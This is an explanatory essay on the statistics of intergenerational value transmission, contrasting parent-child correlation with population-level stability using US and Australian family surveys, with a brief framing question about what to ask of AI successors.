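# Parent-child similarity and population stability in values, and which of them to ask of AI successors

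## Two ways in which values can be preserved

The intergenerational transmission of values is the process by which young people come to share their elders' views of what matters in life. Sociologists, psychologists and political scientists have studied it for decades, mostly by asking parents and their children the same questions. Researchers can compare each child's answers with those of their own parent to measure pairwise similarity, which is how closely each successor resembles its own predecessor. They can also compare the parents as a group with the children as a group to measure population stability, which is how little the distribution of a value changes from one generation to the next.

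Parent-child similarity and population stability in values often don't go together. Surveys of American high-school seniors and their parents in 1965 showed very uneven agreement within families. Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (2001), in *Politics Across Generations*, recall that this seemed all the more surprising because the two generations looked much alike overall.

A population's values can stay the same even when children don't resemble their parents. In an invented town of 1,000 families, each with one parent and one child, every parent has a score from 0 to 100 for how much they value tradition. Someone writes the parents' scores on slips of paper, shuffles them and deals one to each child, who keeps that score for life. On average, only one child draws their own parent's slip, and the strictest traditionalist is as likely as any other parent to raise an iconoclast. Yet the children's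 scores have exactly the same distribution as the parents', with the same average and the same number of people above 80.

In a second town, every child starts with the same score as its parent, and then something (a new school, a war, a television channel) adds 10 points to every child's score. No parent scored above 90, so every child's score still fits on the scale. The most traditional parent still has the most traditional child, and the other families keep their order too, but the town as a whole has shifted by 10 points.

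Which town has preserved its values better depends on whether we compare families or whole communities. If the parents' scores in both towns follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them within 15 points of the average, then a parent and child differ by about 17 points on average in the reshuffled town and by exactly 10 in the shifted town. The shifted town has therefore preserved more within families, but the reshuffled town has preserved more as a community, because its overall distribution of scores hasn't changed.

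The distinction matters for AI because some people compare ceding influence to AI systems with leaving the world to the next generation. They point out that children also differ from their parents, and few parents regard that as a disaster. How reassuring the comparison is depends on what human succession preserves. A parent who accepts a child with unusual views, in a society whose mix of views stays much the same, has not accepted a change in everyone's views at once.

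### Measuring resemblance and movement

In this research, a value is a goal or standard that a person applies across many situations, such as tradition, security or independence. Surveys score a value by asking people how important it is to them. The distribution of the value is the share of people at each score. Its centre is the average score, and its spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from that centre. The shares can change while the average and standard deviation stay the same. For example, a town of moderates with a few extremists at either end can become two mildly opposed camps. Population stability therefore has to cover the shares as well.

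The parent-child correlation is a number from -1 to 1 for how well a parent's position relative to other parents predicts the child's position relative to other children. Write $p_i$ and $c_i$ for the scores of the parent and child in family $i$, $\bar p$ and $\bar c$ for the two generations' averages, and $s_p$ and $s_c$ for their spreads. With $n$ families, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(c_i-\bar c)}{s_p\,s_c}$$

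A family adds to the sum when parent and child fall on the same side of their own generation's average, and subtracts from it when they fall on opposite sides. In the reshuffled town, these contributions cancel except for chance differences, and with 1,000 families $r$ will seldom be more than 0.06 from zero.

The children's scores enter the formula only as distances from the children's own average. Add 10 points to every child and that average rises by 10 as well:

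$$(c_i + 10) - (\bar c + 10) = c_i - \bar c$$

Nothing on the right-hand side has changed, so the correlation stays the same. If three parents score 40, 50 and 60, and their children score 50, 60 and 70 respectively, the deviations from each generation's mean are -10, 0 and 10, and the correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if the children scored 90, 100 and 110 on a longer scale.

Medical statisticians have been warning for decades that correlation does not measure agreement, because doctors used to check a new instrument against an old one by correlating the readings. In *Assessing Agreement Between Methods of Clinical Measurement*, Bland takes the readings of 17 people on two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings correlate at 0.94, and they still do after he adds 100 litres a minute to every reading from one meter. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement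 between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) explains that points on any straight line give a perfect correlation, but two sets of readings agree perfectly only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal. Correlation can also miss a change in spread. If every child stood twice as far from the town's average as its parent did, on the same side, the correlation would be 1 even though the town had become far more divided.

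The regression slope is the number of points by which children's scores rise, on average, for each extra point in the parent's score. It belongs to a straight line:

$$\text{expected child's score} = a + b \times \text{parent's score}, \qquad b = r\,\frac{s_c}{s_p}$$

If the parents in both towns average 50, the reshuffled town has a slope $b$ of 0 and a constant $a$ of 50, because the best guess for any child is the town's average, whoever the parent is. The shifted town has a slope of 1 and a constant of 10. The shifted town's change appears only in the constant, so a researcher who reports only a slope or a correlation leaves that change out.

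The slope and correlation are equal when the two generations have the same spread, but otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose that children inherit half of their parent's deviation from the average, so the slope is 0.5, and that the part of a child's values that the parent's values do not predict has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the parents' standard deviation is also 10, the correlation is about 0.45. If the parents' standard deviation is 5, the correlation drops to 0.24, although children still inherit the same share of their parent's deviation. Jennings and colleagues reported slopes for this reason, since the distributions of their measures changed a good deal over 32 years of surveys.

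They also mention the intraclass correlation, which measures each person's distance from a single average for both generations, so a common shift lowers it. For the shifted town, with a spread of 15, it is 0.8 instead of 1. In their data, the basic findings were the same with all three measures.

A simpler method is to count the pairs who give the same answer. Jennings and Niemi (1966), in *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values*, grant that this has intuitive appeal but rely mainly on correlations, partly because a count of matches uses only the diagonal of the table that sets parents' answers against children's. The count can also be high when parents and children are no more alike than strangers. In a town where nine people in ten are right-handed, pairing parents and children at random would still produce matches in 82 percent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1).

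### Four combinations

The correlation contains no information about the averages, so parent-child similarity can be high or low whether the population is stable or changing. All four combinations occur in ordinary life, and the clearest examples involve things other than values.

| | Stable population | Moving population |
|---|---|---|
| **High pairwise similarity** | Height in Israel | Height in China |
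| **Low pairwise similarity** | Handedness | First names |

Height is the standard example of a trait that runs in families while its average rises. At the start of the twentieth century the statisticians Karl Pearson and Alice Lee asked respondents, many of them students, to measure their relatives. For the 1,078 father-son pairs, University of Mainz's *K. Pearsons Größen von Vätern und Söhnen* gives a correlation of 0.50 and the line

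$$\text{son's height} = 33.89 + 0.514 \times \text{father's height}$$

in inches. The fathers averaged 67.7 inches and the sons 68.7. Had the sons only matched their fathers' average, the slope could have been the same and the constant would have been 32.9. The inch that a whole generation gained is all in the constant.

Pagano and Anoke, in *Mommy's Baby, Daddy's Maybe*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, think that inch is a lot to gain in one generation and suggest that it may be due to the quality of the data. But better measurements show the same pattern. Zhao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Establishment of reference ranges and stability assessment for target height completion rate*, used Chinese survey records from 1989 to 2015 that included both parents' heights. Sons averaged 168.9 cm against 165.1 for their fathers, and daughters 157.9 against 154.4 for their mothers.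 That study does not report a parent-child correlation, but *Maternal Height and Child Growth Patterns*, which pools five cohorts with 7,630 people, reports a correlation of 0.54 between the heights of mothers and their adult children.

A population's average can change a lot in a century. *A century of trends in adult human height* (Bentham, 2016) estimates that South Korean women born in 1996 grew 20.2 cm taller than those born in 1896. The average moved this far even though height is among the most heritable human traits. Genes explain much of who is taller than whom within a generation, but better childhood nutrition and fewer infections can make nearly everyone taller at once. A directional pull is an influence of this kind, which pushes most members of a new generation the same way, so that their deviations do not cancel out.

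Without the pull, height moves to another cell of the table. *Heritability of Body Mass Index Among Familial Generations* covers 447,883 young Israelis and both their parents, with height measured at about age 17 in each generation. Sons averaged 174.6 cm and their fathers 174.0 cm, while daughters averaged 162.2 cm and their mothers 162.1 cm. If Israeli children resemble their parents in height about as much as children elsewhere do, which seems a safe guess, then height here shows high pairwise similarity in a stable population. So a trait can change cells when circumstances change, and presumably a value can too.

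Handedness comes close to the case of the reshuffled town. Roughly a tenth of people in Western populations are left-handed, and most of them have right-handed parents. *The Evolution of Human Handedness* combines 25 studies and finds that only 26 percent of 417 children with two left-handed parents were left-handed themselves. That is above the general rate, so children do resemble their parents somewhat, but a parent's handedness is a poor predictor of the child's.

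The share of left-handers has stayed within a narrow range. *Transmission of human handedness* (Karstadt, Shiff and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that puts it at 7.2 percent in studies from before 1975, 11.7 percent at its peak between 1996 and 2007, and 10.8 percent in the years to 2019. Some of the early rise probably came from schools that stopped making left-handed children write with their right hands, and the definition of a left-hander varies between studies. The share is therefore only roughly stable, but no known society has had a left-handed majority.

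First names belong in the last cell because they show neither parent-child similarity nor population stability. Few children today have a parent's first name, so knowing the parents' names is little help in guessing a child's. The common names also change from one generation to the next, and the old ones sound dated.

### Routes of transmission

Correlations and averages describe the outcome of transmission but don't show who learned what from whom. To describe that, researchers distinguish three routes. Vertical transmission is learning from parents. Oblique transmission is learning from other adults of an older generation, such as teachers. Horizontal transmission is learning from peers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* credits the scheme to a 1981 book by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. *Vertical and horizontal transmission* explains that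 the terms come from epidemiology, where they describe how a disease can spread.

Kashima (2014), in *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, notes that researchers usually study the vertical route by correlating people's characteristics with those of their parents. A low correlation leaves room for the other two routes, and the reshuffled town is the extreme case. Almost every child there gets a score from an adult in the parents' generation who is not their own parent, so the transmission is nearly all oblique. It also preserves the population's scores exactly, because each slip passes to exactly one child. Real teachers and neighbours do not influence children so evenly. One popular teacher may shape hundreds of children and another none, in which case oblique transmission can change a population's values as easily as preserve them.

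## What surveys of parents and children found

No real population is as thoroughly reshuffled as the invented town, but American teenagers of the 1960s came close on some questions. In the spring of 1965, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed 1,669 final-year students at 97 American high schools. It also picked each student's mother or father at random for a separate interview, and reached at least one parent for 94 percent of the students. Many earlier researchers had instead asked people to recall their parents' politics, which made it hard to tell real resemblance from faulty memory.

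### The class of 1965

Both generations rated eight groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, where 50 meant neither warm nor cold. In their 1966 conference paper, Jennings and Niemi first compared the two generations' average ratings, which differed by only 2.2 points across the eight groups. The spreads of the ratings were also extremely similar. Parents and students both gave labour unions an average of 60. The widest gap was 5 points, for Protestants, whom parents rated at 84 and students at 79.

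Despite these similar averages, the parent-child correlations were low, which suggests that the students had not simply picked up their feelings at home. The correlations were 0.36 for feelings about Catholics, 0.30 for Southerners, 0.28 for labour unions, 0.26 for black Americans, 0.22 for Jews, 0.19 for whites, 0.15 for Protestants and 0.12 for big business. Jennings and Niemi found this contrast between generations and families "rather startling".

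They suggest that the lowest correlations are for groups that people seldom think of as groups. Whites and Protestants made up so much of the country that many families would have had no particular attitude to them, and big business may have been too remote. If parents never mention big business, their child has no attitude to copy. That would explain the low correlations but not the matching averages, since children who get no cue at home could in principle end up anywhere on the scale.

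The generations differed more on political issues. Students were up to 10 percentage points more likely than parents to support federal enforcement of school integration, and up to 14 points less likely to support prayers in schools. The parent-child correlations were 0.34 for integration and 0.29 for school prayer. They were lower on whether a Communist who legally won an election should take office (0.13) and whether a community should let someone speak against churches and religion (0.05). Jennings and Niemi point out that hardly any family discusses these last two questions at dinner. All four figures are rank correlations, which use only the order of the answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for the group ratings. The rank correlations for the group ratings range from 0.08 to 0.28.

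Among political values, children resembled their parents most in party identification, with an ordinary correlation of 0.59. About 59 percent of students gave the same broad answer (Democrat, Republican or Independent) as their parent, compared with about 35 percent expected from random pairing. Only about 7 percent identified with the party opposing their parent's.

Even so, the distribution changed, with a smaller share of students than of parents at each end. The survey recorded party identification in seven steps, from strong Democrat to strong Republican. With the steps numbered from 0 to 6, both generations average 2.4. But 36 percent of the parents were strong partisans of one side or the other, against 27 percent of the students, and the share of Independents was almost 12 percentage points higher among the students.

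Parents were clearly more cynical about government than their children, and their cynicism was only weakly related to their children's. Jennings and Niemi built a six-step scale from five questions, such as whether the people running the government are crooked and whether they waste tax money. Twenty-one percent of parents and 5 percent of students were at the most cynical step. The rank correlation between parents and children was only 0.12, so students with deeply cynical parents were almost as trusting as other students. Jennings and Niemi attribute much of the students' trust to schools, because civics lessons at the time praised the American system and avoided its shortcomings.

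*The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (Jennings and Niemi, 1968), the revised version of the paper, gives the same 0.59 for party and adds a comparison with religion. On a measure of association for unordered categories, parents and students scored 0.88 for church affiliation and 0.34 for views on whether the Bible is literally true. Families attend church together, but a child can belong to the same church as its parents without sharing all their beliefs.

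All these surveys compare 18-year-olds with people in their forties at a single date, so they can't separate the effects of generation from those of age. Jennings and Niemi expected the students to become much more cynical within a few years of leaving school. The reassuring results are uncertain for the same reason, because students who matched their parents' average in 1965 might have moved away from it by the time they were 50.

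### The same families over 32 years

For the Michigan project, Jennings and colleagues surveyed the former students again in 1973, 1982 and 1997, and their parents in 1973 and 1982. In all, 935 former students answered in all four rounds, and 636 parent-child pairs, or 41 percent of the original pairs, were complete. In 1997 the researchers added a third generation by sending questionnaires to the former students' children aged 15 and over. Of 1,435 possible respondents, 768 replied.

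They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, so the regression slopes for different questions are easy to compare. The first four columns of figures below relate the former students' answers at each age to their parents' answers in 1965. The last column relates the third generation's answers in 1997 to their own parents' answers that year.

| | Class of 1965 at 18 | At 26 | At 35 | At 50 | Their children at 16 to 20 |
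|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party identification | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Presidential vote | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Church attendance | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| View of the Bible | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| School integration | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Big business against labour unions | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Trust in government | 0.18 | -0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

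The party slope of 0.56 means that at 18 the children of strong Republicans were, on average, about 3.4 steps out of a possible 6 closer to the Republican end of the scale than the children of strong Democrats. By the age of 50 the difference had shrunk to about 1.4 steps. Most of the decline came between 18 and 26, when people leave home, find work and choose partners.

In 1997 the former students were about as old as their parents had been in the first survey, but they resembled those parents less than they had at 18 on nearly every measure. This is evidence against a possibility Jennings and Niemi had raised in 1966, that teenagers might grow into their parents' views once they had mortgages and children of their own. Political knowledge was one of the few exceptions. Its slope stayed close to 0.45 throughout, but it measures knowledge of facts, such as how long a senator serves, rather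 than values.

Some of the fading comes from comparing the children with their parents' old answers, because parents change their minds too. When Jennings and colleagues used the parents' current answers, the 1982 slope for party rose slightly, from 0.33 to 0.38. The slope for big business against labour unions rose from 0.06 to 0.22. On school prayer it rose from 0.28 to 0.44, which was higher than when the children lived at home. Parents and children had evidently moved together on these questions. It isn't clear from the survey whether they were responding alike to new controversies because of something the children learned early on, or were still influencing each other.

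The class of 1965 grew up with the civil rights movement and reached adulthood during the Vietnam War, so critics had wondered whether its parents had unusually little influence. Results from the third generation suggest they did not. At 16 to 20, its members resembled their parents in party and presidential vote about as closely as those parents had once resembled the grandparents, and the resemblance in religion was closer. Only 203 pairs fell in this age group, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of the decline that people expected from weaker family ties.

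The issues on which families passed on their views changed over time. School integration was a major issue in 1965 but no longer was by 1997, and its parent-child slope fell from 0.35 to 0.11. The slope for attitudes to business and labour rose as that division became more important in American politics.

During the same years, many of the distributions moved a long way. The largest change was in trust in government, which was fairly high in 1965 and then collapsed. Jennings and colleagues observe that rates of transmission stayed roughly stable despite such changes. This is the study's most awkward result for anyone who wants to infer population stability from family resemblance.

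Comparing parents and children on a single date can miss a change across the whole population. If an event lowers the trust of both groups by the same amount, they will look as alike afterwards as they did before. A fair test of stability across generations should therefore compare people at similar ages, such as the parents in 1965 with their children in 1997, as well as people interviewed on the same date.

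Families varied a great deal around these averages. In 1966 Jennings and Niemi had been puzzled to find that it made almost no difference whether parent and child felt close, who laid down the rules, or how much the family talked about politics. With more surveys, Jennings and colleagues also measured how steadily each parent had held a view. For the steadiest parents in the original pairs, the slope on school prayer was 0.59, and for the least steady it was -0.09. These estimates are for the two ends of the scale, so most families lie between them. In a later reanalysis, Clinton Jenkins similarly found that parents with consistently liberal or consistently conservative views were more likely to pass them on, according to ICPSR's *Passing political views to the next generation*, a note from the archive that holds the data.

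Children's party identification followed their parents' more closely in families that talked more about politics. Between the second and third generations, the slope was 0.75 in the most political homes and 0.06 in the least. The pattern was reversed for views on school integration in 1965, with a slope of 0.24 in the most political homes and 0.52 in the least. Jennings and colleagues think that teenagers who heard a lot about politics at home were also paying attention to the civil rights movement, which pulled them away from their parents' views. So an upbringing that usually strengthens family resemblance can also leave children more open to a change spreading through their generation.

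None of these figures proves that parents caused the resemblance. A parent and child who live in the same town, attend the same church and watch the same news could agree without either persuading the other, as Jennings and Niemi had already warned. Pete Hatemi, a political scientist, complains in PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* that researchers have nonetheless treated the correlation as evidence of transmission. Penn State's *Children don't necessarily follow their parents' political footsteps* describes research on whether children knew their parents' views in the first place. In one sample, 51.2 percent of children either misidentified their mother's party or rejected it. Pairwise similarity measures agreement whatever its cause, so parents might have contributed less to a high figure than it seems.

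### Students, parents and friends

Geneticists and anthropologists studied parent-child similarity to learn which routes of transmission keep a culture stable. In *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission*, Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues (1982) asked American biology undergraduates 38 questions about religion, politics, entertainment, sports, beliefs and habits. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student attended church or believed in UFOs. The students gave the same questionnaire to their parents and to two friends, one male and one female.

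For the 203 students whose parents both replied, the parent-child correlation averaged 0.57 for religion and 0.32 for politics, and was lower for the other topics. Only 98 students had replies from two friends. Their correlations with those friends were between 0.05 and 0.20, generally lower than with parents but slightly higher on sports and beliefs.

About forty years later, Tamariz, Walker and colleagues ran an updated version at the University of Western Australia (*Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, 2026). They dropped the questions about UFOs and horoscopes, added social media, and collected answers from 1,905 students between March 2020 and May 2023. The students recruited 835 mothers, 696 fathers, 647 grandparents and 1,822 friends. The researchers then combined the 27 questions into eight broader scores by grouping those that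 people tended to answer in similar ways.

| | Average correlation between student and parent |
|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.59 |
| Politics | 0.31 |
| Environmentalism | 0.30 |
| Health | 0.23 |
| Screen use | 0.17 |
| Social life | 0.14 |
| Music | 0.10 |
| Reading | 0.08 |

The figures for religion and politics are almost the same as in 1982, despite the different country and rewritten questions. (One table in the Australian paper seems to swap the two studies' columns, but the order here follows the text.) In both studies, parents and children were much more alike in religion than in politics. In the Michigan study, however, they were about as alike in party identification as in religion. The Australian politics score combines party preference with left-right position, which may partly explain the difference.

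Tamariz and colleagues also reshuffled families, much as in the invented town. For each score, they paired every student with another student's mother, calculated the correlation, and repeated this 10,000 times. They then compared the correlation for real mothers with the reshuffled ones, and did the same for other relatives and friends. The family correlations stood out from the reshuffled ones for religiosity, politics, environmentalism and health. Few did for music, reading, screen use and social life, so a student's own family was not a much better guide to these tastes than a stranger's.

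Yet the students, parents, grandparents and friends gave broadly similar distributions of answers to each question. Reading therefore looks like another case of low pairwise similarity in a fairly stable population, though the evidence for stability is weaker than in the Michigan study. Tamariz and colleagues mention the similar distributions in passing and don't test them, and "broadly similar" could cover differences much larger than 2.2 points in 100.

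The sample is also a weak basis for conclusions about whole generations. The students all attended one university and took part for course credit, and 72 percent of them were women. Many recruited nobody, and most of the others recruited only a few people. Parents who fill in a questionnaire at their child's request may well be closer to that child than other parents are, which could raise the correlations. The parents of students at one university also don't represent Australians in their fifties. If their answers resemble their children's in the aggregate, this may reflect the sort of families who send children there more than the stability of Australian values.

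The Michigan study is stronger evidence on this point because its sample was national and its interviewers recruited the parents directly. However, it missed the about 26 percent of that age group who had dropped out of school before the final year.

### How much resemblance a correlation of 0.3 represents

Many of the correlations in these surveys lie near 0.3, and it is easy to read too much or too little into such a number. Suppose that a value follows a bell curve, with the same average and spread in both generations, and that the scores of parents and children vary together in the standard way (statisticians call this a bivariate normal distribution). The chance that a parent and child fall on the same side of the median is then

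$$P(\text{same side}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. For unrelated people $r$ is 0 and the chance is 50 percent. For $r = 0.3$ it is about 60 percent. If we know that a parent is more traditional than most parents, and bet that the child is more traditional than most children, we'll win six times in ten instead of five.

The size of the gap between parent and child follows from the variance of the difference between their scores. If both generations have a standard deviation of $s$, then

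$$\text{Var}(c - p) = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r)$$

For a child and somebody else's parent, $r$ is 0 and the variance of their difference is $2s^2$, so the typical gap within a family is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times the gap between strangers. With $r = 0.3$ that is 0.84, which makes a parent and child only about 16 percent closer than strangers. In the reshuffled town, a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the average gap from 17 points to 14.

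| Correlation | Example | Same side of the median | Gap smaller than between strangers by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Reading, Australia | 53% | 4% |
| 0.12 | Rating of big business, US | 54% | 6% |
| 0.30 | Environmentalism, Australia | 60% | 16% |
| 0.36 | Rating of Catholics, US | 62% | 20% |
| 0.59 | Religiosity, Australia | 70% | 36% |

The percentages are only a guide, because real answers don't follow a bell curve exactly and unreliable answers lower the correlations. The percentages also understate the resemblance in unusual families. Under the same assumptions, about 22 percent of parents in the top tenth have a child who is also in the top tenth, more than twice the 10 percent expected by chance.

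The same arithmetic helps explain the 1965 thermometer ratings. Suppose that ratings of a typical group had a standard deviation of 20 points in each generation. With a correlation of about 0.24, the average of the eight that Jennings and Niemi reported, a parent and child would differ by about 20 points on average. The two generations' average ratings differed by only 2.2 points because some children rated a group higher than their parents did and others rated it lower, so the differences almost cancelled out.

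## How measurement error and shared values distort the figures

Parents and children look dissimilar while whole generations look alike partly because of the surveys themselves. People misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer in a passing mood, and these errors lower a parent-child correlation much more than they change an average. A correlation can also be low because nearly everyone holds the value, in which case families may have passed it on almost perfectly.

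### Noise in the answers

Suppose that each person has a settled view, and that their answer is this view plus a random error unrelated to anything else. The reliability of a question is the share of the variance in the answers that comes from settled views rather than errors. Random errors don't make parents' and children's answers vary together, but they do widen the spread of both, and the correlation formula divides by those spreads. The result is known as attenuation:

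$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_p R_c}$$

Here $R_p$ and $R_c$ are the reliabilities of the parents' and children's answers. If the true correlation is 0.5, the measured correlation will be 0.4 when both reliabilities are 0.8, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. A regression slope is multiplied only by the parents' reliability, because its formula divides by the parents' variance alone.

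The same errors mostly cancel out in an average. If they have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for 1,669 students will typically be off by only about 0.4 points (15 divided by the square root of 1,669). Surveying more families makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the attenuation.

Noise can still distort a comparison of whole generations. If the true spread of a value halved from 10 points to 5, random errors with a spread of 15 points would make the measured spread fall only from about 18 to 16. Errors that lean one way don't cancel out. If people overstate their tolerance because it sounds better, the average will be too high however many people answer, but the difference between generations will be right if both overstate it equally.

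A researcher who knows the reliabilities can use the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. Dalton (1980), in *Reassessing Parental Socialization*, made a more elaborate correction to the results of the 1965 survey of American students and their parents. He used several questions to measure each underlying attitude. What a person's answers have in common is a better guide to the attitude than any single answer, so he estimated how closely parents and children agreed on that common part. He found "quite substantial" family agreement in areas besides party loyalty, and concluded that other researchers had underestimated the family's role.

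Correcting for measurement error narrows the contrast between the large gaps within families and the small difference between generations, but is unlikely to remove it. The students' ratings of eight social groups had an average correlation of about 0.24 with their parents' ratings. If the reliability of the ratings was 0.6 in both generations, which is only a guess, the true correlation was 0.40. If the answers had a spread of 20 points, the typical gap between a parent and child would shrink by nearly a third, from about 20 points to 14, which is still six times the difference between the two generations' averages. Noise could explain the whole contrast only if the reliabilities were as low as 0.24.

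The correction also assumes that each answer reflects a settled view. A student who has never thought about big business and picks a number because an interviewer is waiting has no true score to recover. When students answer this way, the corrected correlation describes only the part of the answers that reflects something lasting, which may be small.

Noise is a less likely explanation for the low correlations in the Australian study. The students answered the questionnaire again a few weeks later, and Tamariz and colleagues found that a student's two sets of answers matched more closely than the answers of any two relatives or friends. That comparison pools all the questions, so it could hide a few unreliable ones. But only a great deal of noise could reduce a strong family resemblance in reading habits to a correlation of 0.08.

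### Stable averages from unstable scores

Psychologists who study racial bias have argued over a similar pattern. Implicit tests use people's reactions to words and pictures, often how fast they sort them, to estimate how readily they associate a race with good or bad things. A person's score can change a lot from one test to the next, but the averages for towns and campuses are much steadier.

In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) defend the model they proposed in 2017. They think researchers learn more by treating implicit bias as a feature of situations, because surroundings bring certain associations to mind. In data from 18 campuses, the correlation between a first and a later test was 0.25 for individuals but 0.72 for campus averages. Individual scores also predict behaviour only weakly, whereas regional averages correlate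 with racial disparities in health, school discipline and police use of force.

Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, reply that implicit bias is probably a trait of individuals that the tests measure badly. Averaging many noisy scores cancels the errors, so if people on some campuses are slightly more biased than people on others, the campus averages will be stable.

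It takes very little clustering to produce this result. Suppose that individual scores have a variance of 100, of which 25 is lasting and 75 is noise. The correlation between two tests of the same people is then 0.25. Suppose also that 2 of those 25 units are differences between campuses, and that 100 students take the test on each campus. Averaging divides the other 23 units and the noise by 100, but leaves the differences between campuses alone:

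$$r_{\text{campus}} = \frac{2 + 0.23}{2 + 0.23 + 0.75} \approx 0.75$$

If the campuses did not differ, averaging would shrink the lasting part and the noise equally, and the correlation would stay at 0.25. When Payne and colleagues randomly reshuffled real students among the campuses, the correlation for campus averages did fall to about the level for individuals. So averaging can't create stability unless the groups really differ.

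Both sides accept this, and Payne and colleagues complain that their critics have merely restated their model. The averages can't show whether biased people gather on certain campuses or the campuses make people more biased. Connor and Evers tested this by removing the highest scorers from high-bias campuses and the lowest scorers from low-bias ones. The campus averages became less stable, which they took as evidence that the stability depended on individuals. Payne and colleagues object that surroundings can have lasting effects on individuals too. If a student walks past a Confederate monument every day and scores higher on both tests as a result, removing that student's scores also removes the monument's effect from the data.

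Connor and Evers also showed that implicit bias is slightly higher on Sundays than on Fridays. The pattern across weekdays repeated with a correlation of 0.95, although the weekday explains only about 0.01 percent of the variance in individual scores. An average can therefore be very stable even when the influence behind it is tiny. Connor and Evers presented the weekday result as an absurd consequence of the rival view, while Payne and colleagues think such a difference could matter across a large population.

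Repeated testing can separate noise from lasting differences. Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai (2023), in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*, gave 960 people the same implicit bias test several times and estimated that half of the variance in scores reflects individual differences. Combining several tests also roughly doubled the variance shared with people's stated attitudes. So people do differ in lasting ways, though perhaps because they live in different surroundings. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) point out that calling the test noisy partly assumes that it should measure a stable trait, which not everyone accepts.

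Tracking people who move would provide a better test. A student who transfers from a high-bias campus to a low-bias one should keep a high score if the bias is a personal trait, but drift towards the new campus's average if it comes from the surroundings. Researchers would have to compare these students with similar ones who stayed, since students who transfer may already differ from those who don't.

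The same two explanations could apply to values. People may have settled values that surveys measure badly, in which case parents and children are more alike than they seem. Or people may take their answers largely from their surroundings, in which case the population's values will be stable only as long as the surroundings are. A survey of parents and children in one place can't distinguish between these explanations, but studying families that emigrate could help.

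### A hidden trait that families pass on

If the correlation between parents and children is 0.30, the correlation between grandparents and grandchildren is not necessarily 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Stuhler (2025), in *Multigenerational Inequality*, a review of research on education, income and wealth, calls multiplying the correlations this way the "iterated regression fallacy". Francis Galton, who did much to invent regression, also made this mistake.

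The multiplication goes wrong if families pass on something that the survey captures only partly. In Stuhler's simplest model, a person's measured outcome $y$ depends on a hidden trait $e$ and on chance $u$, and the child inherits part of the parent's trait:

$$y_t = \rho\, e_t + u_t, \qquad e_t = \lambda\, e_{t-1} + v_t$$

The subscript $t$ counts generations, and $v$ is the part of the child's trait that does not come from the parent. With $y$ and $e$ on a standard scale, $\rho$ is the correlation between the trait and the outcome, and $\lambda$ is the correlation between the parent's and child's traits. For relatives $k$ generations apart, the correlation in the measured outcome is

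$$r_k = \rho^2 \lambda^k$$

The factor $\rho^2$ appears only once, however many generations separate the two people, because we measure only those two. Multiplying parent-child correlations wrongly applies it again for every generation. If $\lambda$ is 0.75 and $\rho^2$ is 0.4, parents and children correlate at 0.30, and grandparents and grandchildren at 0.225.

| Generations apart | Multiplying 0.30 | Hidden trait |
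|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

If the answer differs from the trait only because of survey error, $\rho^2$ is the reliability, and the first row of the table is the attenuation formula again. But they can differ for other reasons. For example, a family might pass on a general respect for authority, which only partly determines how often each member goes to church.

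Most studies of education, income and wealth find that correlations across several generations are higher than you would get by multiplying the parent-child correlations. In German data on schooling, the model implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the hidden advantages of parents and children, nearly 50 percent higher than the correlation between their years of schooling. Values may not behave the same way.

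The Australian study allows a rough test because some students also recruited grandparents. Tamariz and colleagues analysed 223 families with at least one grandparent, one parent and one friend, averaging the scores when there were several relatives of the same kind. In the table below, the "Product" column gives the expected correlation between grandparents and students, calculated by multiplying the grandparent-parent and parent-student correlations.

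| | Grandparent-parent | Parent-student | Product | Grandparent-student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Environmentalism | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Health | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Politics | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Screen use | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Social life | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Music | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Reading | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

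The observed correlation is higher than the product in all eight rows, as the hidden-trait model predicts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every row comes from the same 223 families. In a sample that small, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.1. The gaps for environmentalism and health are large enough to take seriously, but those for reading and social life are not.

If the model is right, dividing the last column by the first gives the true correlation between parents and students. The result is 0.80 for religiosity and 0.85 for both environmentalism and health. It would be surprising if families passed on their attitudes to exercise and diet more faithfully than their religion, so something else is probably raising the grandparents' figures.

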